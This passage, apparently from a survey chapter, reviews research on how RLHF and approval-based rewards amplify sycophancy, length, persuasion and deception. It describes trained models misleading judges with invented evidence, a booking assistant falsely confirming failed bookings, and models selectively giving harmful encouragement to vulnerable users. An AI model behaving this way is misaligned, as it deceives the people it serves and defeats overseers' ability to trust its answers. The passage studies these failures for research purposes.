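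When the pressure is weak, training makes agreement more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues use this mean-gap condition in their experiments because it is easy to measure. Under stronger pressure, the highest scores matter most and can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the remaining 5%, which are superbly explained, have a reward of 3. Agreement has the higher average, and at pressure 1 its share rises from 30% to 37%. At pressure 2, the few superb corrections outweigh that advantage, and agreement falls from 30% to 13%.

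A rare answer that scores highly can also be a bad one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The base model gives each of two reasonable answers 49% of the time and a third, the worst, 2% of the time. The third has a superficial feature that earns it the highest reward. Anyone who checked the reward model on ordinary output would find that higher scores generally went with better answers, because the third answer is so rare. If the third answer's reward were one point above the other two, a pressure of 4 would raise its share from 2% to about 53%.

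### From the raters' choices to the reward

Training needs a gap in the rewards before it can enlarge anything. Shapira and colleagues trace that gap to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, since no other comparison bears directly on which group should score higher. For each such pair they take the probability *P* that raters choose the agreeing answer, convert it into log-odds, and average the results:

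$$B = \text{average of } \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

If the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the developer has unlimited votes, the average reward gap is exactly *B*. In the illustration, *P* is always 0.62 and *B* is 0.49.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons even when the gap, *B*, is negative. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers beat the corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so grovelling that it wins only 2% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but *B* is slightly negative because log-odds give great weight to lopsided defeats. Training would still increase agreement, because it soon makes the grovelling answers rare and the other agreeing answers more common. At a pressure of 1, agreement would rise from 30% to about 37%.

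A real reward model only approximates the raters' choices, but Shapira and colleagues also prove that a large enough bias carries over to the model despite its errors. For example, if every probability lies between 10% and 90%, a *B* of 0.49 guarantees a reward gap in favour of agreement as long as the reward model's predictions are off by less than about 4 percentage points on average.

Votes can favour agreement with the user without favouring any particular opinion. Raters might prefer one reply because it agrees with a user who supports a tax, and another because it agrees with a user who opposes it. A reward model can learn from both that agreement scores well, so balancing the data between supporters and opponents would not remove the bias.

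Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they hold the same mistaken belief as the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Arena users vote on answers to their own prompts, but nobody seems to have tested the conjecture.

### Tilted rewards in practice

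Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. They started with factual questions from standard tests. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others the user challenged an answer the chatbot had already given. For each prompt they had a language model write 64 replies backing the user and 64 sticking to the facts, then scored all 128 with public reward models built from human preferences.

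The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for three reward models, the largest about 17 times as big as the smallest, so a bigger model did not by itself solve the problem. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers then split the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement or correction, and applied best-of-N sampling to a separate chatbot. As N grew, sycophantic answers became more common where the reward favoured agreement and less common where it favoured correction, as the theory predicts. The same chatbot was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it. Because the reward favoured correction on most prompts, a developer who tracked only the average across all prompts could see sycophancy fall while it rose on a third of them.

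The 30% to 40% figure may partly reflect style. The researchers told the language model to support the user in one group of replies and to put accuracy first in the other. The supportive replies may have sounded warmer or more certain, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. But the theory doesn't depend on this figure, and the best-of-N test confirms that the tilt, whatever its cause, predicts which way the behaviour will move.

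*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company's chatbots kept bringing goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The cause was a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same task without either word.

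The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The word also spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, where this reward had never applied. OpenAI concluded that the habit had carried over from the Nerdy setting, and it found many mentions of goblins in the model-written examples it later used to train GPT-5.5. The reward was OpenAI's own and not a count of users' votes, so the case isn't evidence of what the public likes. It does show that a developer can reward a habit for months without noticing, and that the habit can spread beyond the setting where the developer rewarded it.

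### When the score rises and quality falls

Shapira and colleagues assume that the reward model records raters' preferences almost perfectly, so any fault comes from the raters. But in practice a reward model learns from a limited number of votes, and it gives some answers high scores that raters would not have given them. Optimising hard for the model's scores makes those answers more common. The reward then keeps rising while the quality it should measure stops improving or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

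Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the public. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, optimised a chatbot to score highly on these smaller models, and scored the chatbot's answers with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

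Two simple formulas fitted the gold score *R*:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The distance *d* measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from the base model's. It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant *a* sets how fast quality improves early on, and *b* sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. With best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at a distance of *a*/(2*b*), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then found that it also held for 60,000.

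Larger reward models and more training data both gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. The usual drift penalty kept the chatbot from moving as far from its starting point, much as ending training early would have, but it did not improve the answers at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may depend on their settings.

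The gold model had learned from human ratings, so the fall in its score means that the answers became less like what raters prefer. The answers may or may not have become less accurate. If those raters had liked flattery, flattering answers would have scored higher. Collecting more votes reduces the errors that Gao and colleagues studied but, as on a leaderboard, it does not remove a preference that most raters share.

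More votes are also a slow remedy for over-optimisation, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They derived how much real improvement a developer can get from *M* comparisons when the trained model may diverge from the base model by at most *K*:

$$\text{gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The logarithm arises because the best of a set of answers improves only slowly as the set grows. Comparisons can at most help a developer find the best of the answers that people compared. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 random answers lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9, so a thousand times as many candidates increase the winner's lead over the average by only about half. The formula also implies that *K* should grow in line with log *M*. A smaller limit wastes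 some of the votes, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on prompts from Arena, again with a large reward model in place of people. As they increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable quality closely followed the predicted curve. The curve still fitted when they added noise that reversed about a third of the votes, although a plain logarithm then fitted about as well. Either way, quality grew very slowly with more comparisons. Collecting new votes on the trained model's own answers and retraining the reward model can also help, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gains shrink with each repetition.

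Quality doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model which overrates every answer by the same amount would do no damage, because it would still rank them correctly. An error does harm when it favours something the model can produce more of. In one of the paper's cases, a reworded prompt raised the score for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new explanations copied the expected wording, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

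Sometimes there is no early improvement either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a model's reward and accuracy as it trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 50% to 33%, although the model had barely changed from its starting point. By the end, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average and had more citations and legal jargon, which could easily have made them look better to a client.

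### How answers grew longer

Length is the style feature for which the evidence of amplification is oldest. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained small chatbots on three sets of preferences. The longer answer was the preferred one only a little more than half the time, but RLHF made the chatbots' answers longer in every case:

| Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred | Average length before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length |
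|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of answers to general questions | 55.7% | 100 to 230 tokens | 2% |
| Upvotes on a technical question site | 59.6% | 203 to 257 tokens | 53% |
| Computer-generated preferences about dialogues | 63.1% | 59 to 94 tokens | 27% |

For the last column, Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On the general questions, almost all of the improvement in reward disappeared. The weakest preference for length produced the largest increase in length, partly because the technical answers were already close to the maximum.

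Much of the exaggeration happened before any reinforcement learning. On the general questions, the reward model's scores for different answers to the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.72 with the answers' length, far more than a 55.7% preference for longer answers would suggest. The reward model had difficulty learning from most votes. The votes it learned easily tended to favour the longer answer, and so did most of its confident mistakes. Reinforcement learning then optimised for this exaggerated preference. The drift penalty had a weight of 0.04, equivalent to a pressure of 25 in Shapira and colleagues' formula, though a training run may stop well before it reaches the formula's prediction.

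Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a rule that scored answers only by length. On the general questions, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original chatbot's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. RLHF may have taught the chatbot little besides length, or the judges may have liked long answers too. But the longest of eight answers from the original chatbot won only 48% of the time, despite being longer still. Training for length had evidently changed the writing in some other way, perhaps by making it more descriptive.

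The bias was easier to remove from some votes than from others. When the researchers balanced the technical votes so that longer answers didn't win more often, the chatbot's answers shrank to 148 tokens, and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. Balancing the dialogue data in the same way hardly weakened the link between length and reward.

These were small models by today's standards, but the pattern has lasted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in methods that train directly on votes without a separate reward model, with smaller models relying more on length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) still describe needless length as a persistent flaw of models trained by reinforcement learning, and under RLHF they blame reward models that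 favour wordy answers. Models trained on checkable rewards, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems, may also write more, but because extra reasoning helps rather than because people prefer longer answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) found that the length of answers under such rewards could grow or collapse depending on the training data.

The usual remedy is to subtract a charge for every extra word, but a model can then earn reward by being brief, whether or not its answer is any good. Li, Lou and their co-workers multiply the reward by a factor that falls with length instead:

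$$\text{new reward} = \text{reward} \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha \cdot \dfrac{\text{length}}{\text{average length}}}$$

If *α* were 0.5, an answer of average length would keep two-thirds of its reward, and one twice as long would keep half. A very short, useless answer would keep nearly all of its reward, but that reward would be small to begin with. In the researchers' tests, this method held length down while performance stayed about the same as with ordinary training.

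### Penalising a single habit

Shapira and colleagues propose a similar correction for sycophancy. During training, the developer would subtract an amount *λ* from the reward of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the earlier illustration, *λ* is 0.5 at any pressure, which exactly cancels the raters' bias and keeps the share of agreeing answers at the base model's 30%. When the reward already favours correction, *λ* is zero and training proceeds as normal. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the base model, this penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. In theory, the developer therefore gives up as little as possible of what else the model would have learned from the votes.

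Shapira and colleagues have not tried the penalty in training. It would need software that can detect when a user holds a false belief and when an answer endorses it, and a model trained against the penalty could learn forms of agreement that the software misses. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a comparable penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Whether the carefully sized version keeps more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one remains untested.

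Penalizing any one habit may also encourage another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also began to express more confidence and got more open-ended trivia questions wrong. Its scores on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had started, so the penalty caused the changes, not RLHF in general. Hedges and qualifications add length, which may be why the model dropped them.

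A developer could easily miss this, because the usual test of a corrected reward model is to have it score a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can distinguish a penalty that removed a bias from one that moved the pressure to a different bias. The difference appears only in the answers a model gives after training on the corrected reward. The researchers reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases of this kind, and none of the papers reported enough evidence to show that the bias had gone rather than moved. They recommend optimising at least two models against any corrected reward and measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the models' answers.

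## When a model learns to persuade rather than to be right

If training doubles the length of a model's answers, raters who prefer long answers can notice and object. But raters can also reward something they cannot see, and then looking at the answers does not help them much.

When training on approval only makes an answer more pleasing, the judge can see everything about the answer. The leap-year voter can see the heading and the compliment, though she may not notice how far they swayed her. She can't spot a convincing error without a rule she only half remembers or, in harder cases, a long document, a specialist's training or an afternoon of testing. With manipulation, the model gets a better rating by hiding something it did or by changing what the judge believes or does. Suppose an airline's server rejects a booking and the chatbot tells the customer that her seat is confirmed. She can't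 see the rejection, so she gives the polite confirmation a thumbs up.

A reference to a journal article looks like formatting, but it is a false claim if the article doesn't exist. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that invented sources look like real ones until somebody looks them up, and that developers skip this step when they collect preferences because it is expensive. Other statements would pass a fact-check and still mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) counted four kinds of slippery language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers earned the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, and all four kinds became more common in a test called Marketplace.

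This can happen even if the developer doesn't want it and the model has no plan to deceive. The amplification that Shapira and colleagues proved for agreement with false beliefs also applies to errors that raters overlook, if those errors are correlated with high reward.

### Wrong answers that pass a short check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes people worse at spotting a model's mistakes. They hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, to judge answers to questions about long passages. Each judge saw the passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which was right, though the passage alone would have taken about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. In a second task, ten students with Python experience judged computer programs.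 They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Judges in both tasks earned more money for correct verdicts.

The models were small, with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on Arena's votes and another on people's verdicts about arguments of this kind. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated one by rewarding a program if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

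RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their answers more often and made more mistakes in judging them:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
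| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares errors on the same problems. In the second row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

Judges put in about as much effort after RLHF as before. They used their full three minutes on the reading task in both cases, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the model's errors had changed. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one choice and end by defending the other, which exposed the mistake. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was more relevant. In a question about academic publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer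 with quotations full of dollar figures, and the judge agreed because of the statistics.

The trained model's programs had fewer of the small helper functions that make code easy to follow. Judges who couldn't follow the logic relied on a few simple tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. In one example, both models wrote wrong programs. The trained model's program passed 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, while the earlier model's passed 58.3%. The earlier model's program was still easier to reject, because its mistake was obvious.

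Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. The damage therefore came from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### A disputed experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a serious problem with the reading experiment. Its code cut off most of each passage before the model saw it, and in about 86% to 88% of cases, too little was left to determine the answer. The reward models never saw the passage. So during training, the model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't have recognised it. The model could improve little except how convincingly it argued. When the critics retrained the model this way, it gave the same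 letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version of the experiment that used Arena's votes. They gave the whole passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer Llama model that could take in long texts, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, the model learned little from training, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. In the programming task, the software had shortened about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may by itself have favoured dense code.

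Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because a real supervisor has no time to check every answer against a long article. That reasonably describes some supervision, but their original paper had presented its setup as ordinary RLHF without mentioning these limits. A company that noticed them would presumably fix them.

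The critics did not repeat the part with human judges, so that result stands. People with the passage in front of them accepted many more wrong answers from a model that had practised sounding right. But the experiment is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches a model to do this. Together, the two sets of results suggest that a model learns to persuade when it cannot find the right answer or the reward cannot distinguish it from a wrong one. Otherwise, being right is a good way to score. Developers are most at risk when they train models on questions that neither their raters nor their reward models can check, and such questions become more common as models take on harder work.

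### Learning which users to mislead

Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval gives models a reason to mislead. They say this has already happened in deployed systems, but through training on ratings from users rather than paid raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study that Carroll co-led, examined that kind of training. The researchers started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to be safe. The model chatted with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then retrained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations and repeated the cycle.

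They set up four situations in which an honest reply could earn a worse rating:

- A user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a thumbs down on hearing of it.
- A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful, such as going back to a drug, and rewards encouragement.
- A user is undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking, and has a good experience in the short term if he tries it.
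- A user asks a political question in a way that gives away his own opinion.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The booking assistant told users that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. The model told the undecided users less about the drawbacks, and they took the harmful step much more often. On politics, the model came to agree strongly with even extreme views. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

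In these tests every user gave exploitable feedback, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a hard truth. So Williams and colleagues also tried a mix in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and those users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. The same thing happened when the descriptions did not present the 2% as gullible, so the model could identify them from other differences in the descriptions.

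An average rating would never reveal this. If the model misbehaved with every one of the 2%, a developer who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13% chance (0.98^100) of seeing no misconduct, and would otherwise probably see only a few isolated cases. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal it either, because the model that targeted 2% of its users scored the same on them as it had before training.

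The researchers tried two remedies, with disappointing results. When they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, scores on safety benchmarks improved but the harmful therapy advice hardly declined. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but the booking assistant went from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to subtly steering users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Customers may never realize that the assistant talked them out of a trip, whereas they would discover a false confirmation at the airport.

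The study used simulated users rather than real people, because repeatedly deploying a model that might encourage drug use would have been costly and unethical. The researchers designed these users to be exploitable, and they call the smoking scenario unrealistic. The study therefore doesn't measure how many real users reward bad advice. It does show that a model can learn to give such users bad advice even if they are few, as long as it can recognise them.

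A model in training normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. A user who rates her own conversation, however, has often revealed her hopes, worries and opinions in it. An Arena visitor is somewhere in between, since the models aren't told who she is, but she may have revealed in her question what she would like to hear.

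### Competing for an audience

Companies, candidates and influencers may have more direct reasons to train a model on approval, because they want people to buy, vote or share. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with two models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. An audience of 20 invented characters, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between two versions of each message. The researchers then trained each model on the versions that most of the audience chose. In a second method, called text feedback, each model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

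The audience saw the messages but not the facts behind them. To measure how training affected accuracy, El and Zou had GPT-4o compare each message with its source. The results for text feedback are below. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained and untrained versions equally.

| What GPT-4o looked for | Qwen: win rate after training | Qwen: share of messages, before and after | Llama: win rate after training | Llama: share of messages, before and after |
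|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 50.5% | 0.91% to 1.27% | 55.9% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | 53.0% | 5.70% to 7.23% | 54.9% | 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 53.0% | 26.69% to 29.87% | 54.9% | 23.02% to 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | 57.5% | 1.66% to 4.79% | 52.4% | 7.78% to 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 57.5% | 1.60% to 1.86% | 52.4% | 0.98% to 1.37% |

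Some of the additions were small. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Readers would have had no reason to doubt either detail, and a specific detail can make a message sound better informed.

The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter even though its posts also became more popular, so posts could gain popularity without more invented facts. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation grew by about 40% with almost no gain in popularity. Most of the absolute changes were small. Llama's misrepresentation, for example, rose by about three pitches in every thousand.

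The paper's abstract gives a slightly different impression because it combines results from separate runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, and the one that raised it by 14.0% gained 5.9 points. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain of 4.9 points with Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation, although Llama's own increase was 26.2%. The social media figures do come from a single run.

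El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and education instead of life stories. The trained models again became more popular, but the harms were less consistent. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average and populist rhetoric by 19%, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The evidence that competing for approval makes messages less honest is therefore fairly consistent for exaggerated advertising and populism, but much weaker for invented news.

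Real people agreed with the simulated audience in the one case the researchers tested. Asked which description would make them more likely to buy, they chose the trained Llama model's pitch over the untrained one's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The test measured only preference, so it doesn't show whether people preferred the inaccurate pitches in particular. The simulated shoppers also never received the product, whereas real customers may later punish a false claim when they find that the watch case isn't silicone.

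### What persuasion training did to accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, measured persuasion with real people on a far larger scale. Its three experiments included 76,977 UK adults, most of whom talked with a language model that was trying to change their minds about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after. The conversations averaged nine minutes. The researchers also used a language model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from these conversations, and professional fact-checkers confirmed on a sample that its ratings were reasonable.

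To make models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. They then used best-of-N sampling, with at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With open Llama models, this method shifted opinions by a further 2.32 points, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. A small Llama model went from shifting opinions by about 6 points to about 9, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, at 0.63 points on average.

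Instructions had a bigger effect on accuracy than the reward model did. The most persuasive instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to be persuasive, and worked better than storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values. But under this instruction, only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

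The number of claims a model made, true or false, best predicted how persuasive it was. Each extra claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, inaccurate ones gave no additional advantage. When they told one large Llama model to make things up, it became less accurate but not more persuasive. Falsehoods therefore look more like a by-product than a cause of persuasion, because a model that keeps producing claims to support its side gets more of them wrong.

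The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the study's average conversation. The system would seem well informed, and the person talking to it would not have time to check 22 claims.

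The model here was rewarded for changing people's opinions, not for winning their approval, and people may move towards a view without liking the chatbot that argued for it. The study is therefore direct evidence about training for persuasion but only indirect evidence about training on votes. The participants were also paid, and it is unclear how many people would choose to argue with a chatbot about housing policy for nine minutes. However, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues thought that AI might eventually surpass even the best human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than human experts in written conversation.

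### What an opponent changes

More persuasive models do not always leave people worse informed. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of reading questions as Wen and colleagues, but only the AI models could see the stories, not the judges they were trying to persuade. In a debate, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In a "consultancy", a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked it questions.

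| Who judged | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% correct | 88% correct |
| AI judges | 48% correct | 54% correct | 76% correct |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by choosing the most convincing of several arguments. As persuasiveness rose, the judge's accuracy fell with a lone consultant but improved with two debaters. These comparisons used AI judges, so it is less certain whether people would respond the same way.

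Debates and consultancies used the same selection method, but only debates had an opponent. A lone consultant with a wrong answer can choose the sentences that support it and leave out the paragraph that refutes it. A judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know what to ask for, and judges' most common mistake in consultancies was failing to draw out such passages. In a debate, the opponent has read the story too and wins by producing the missing paragraph. Better debaters found stronger arguments for both sides, but the side with the right answer improved more because the text supported it.

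Debaters also needed a way to prove what they said. The software marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, and judges knew to trust only marked ones. Without this, Khan and colleagues note, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story, and the judge could not have told which was real. Wen and colleagues' judges had the actual passage, but they had only three minutes, no marked quotations and nobody arguing the other side, and they accepted invented evidence.

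A vote on Arena also puts two answers side by side, but unlike in a debate, each model writes without seeing the other's answer and gains nothing by pointing out a mistake. If the answers contradict each other, the voter learns that at least one is wrong, but she gets no warning when both contain the same error. A user who rates a single reply with a thumbs up is even closer to the judge in a consultancy.

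Later studies with human judges mostly support the findings of Khan and colleagues. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. After a consultancy, accuracy fell most among people who started with mainstream scientific views, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

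*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without giving the debaters private access to a text. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. Even after a debate, people did little better than they would have by guessing between the two answers.

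Debate had mixed results when AI models were the judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop may have been due to chance. Carro and colleagues also cite earlier studies with disappointing results. In 2022, short debates failed to help judges with these same reading questions. A 2024 study found that when the debaters had no information the judge lacked, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

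*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) partly explains when a critic helps. One AI model solved a programming or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once the critic had spoken. A single criticism gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. With only five combinations tested, it is plausible but not established that a critic helps when it is better than the judge and the judge checks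 its claims.

In all of these experiments, the debaters were finished models. Training a model to win debates is a harder test, because it optimises persuasion directly and gives the model many chances to discover what a particular judge overlooks. Carro and colleagues report mixed first results from 2026. In one study, models trained through debate exploited the reward less than models trained in the ordinary way with an AI judge. In another, debate training improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit their judge's mistakes.

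## What happens when AI judges stand in for voters

Collecting votes from people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model, called an AI judge, choose the better answer instead. The AI judges of 2024 favored style as voters did, and may have favored it more strongly, even though they processed both answers in full and a hurried voter might not. The newest judges seem to give less weight to attractive presentation than people do, but they have other preferences, including one for answers they wrote themselves.

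### Cheap, fast and consistent

LMArena wrote in October 2024 that developers were optimising most language models with an AI judge or a reward model instead of human preference. AI judges are much cheaper than human ones. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, or about 4 cents an answer. They estimated that human scores would have cost $5,000 to $7,500, or at least $2.50 an answer.

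The developer gives the judge a question, two answers and instructions, such as to consider accuracy and clarity, and the judge replies "A" or "B". Some judges tend to favor whichever answer comes first, so careful researchers ask twice, with the order reversed, and record a tie if the judge picks a different answer each time.

Unlike a reward model, an AI judge is usually a general-purpose chatbot that wasn't trained on the votes it replaces. But its developer probably trained it with RLHF, so it has also learned what people like to read.

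An AI judge can amplify a bias it inherits from voters because it is more consistent than they are. Suppose voters share a mild preference for long answers but differ in their other preferences, so that the longer answer wins 56% of their votes. A judge with the same mild preference and fewer idiosyncratic ones might pick the longer answer 70% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer answer's reward advantage would then be 0.85 instead of 0.24, and training would start from that larger gap.

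### Judges that forgave factual errors

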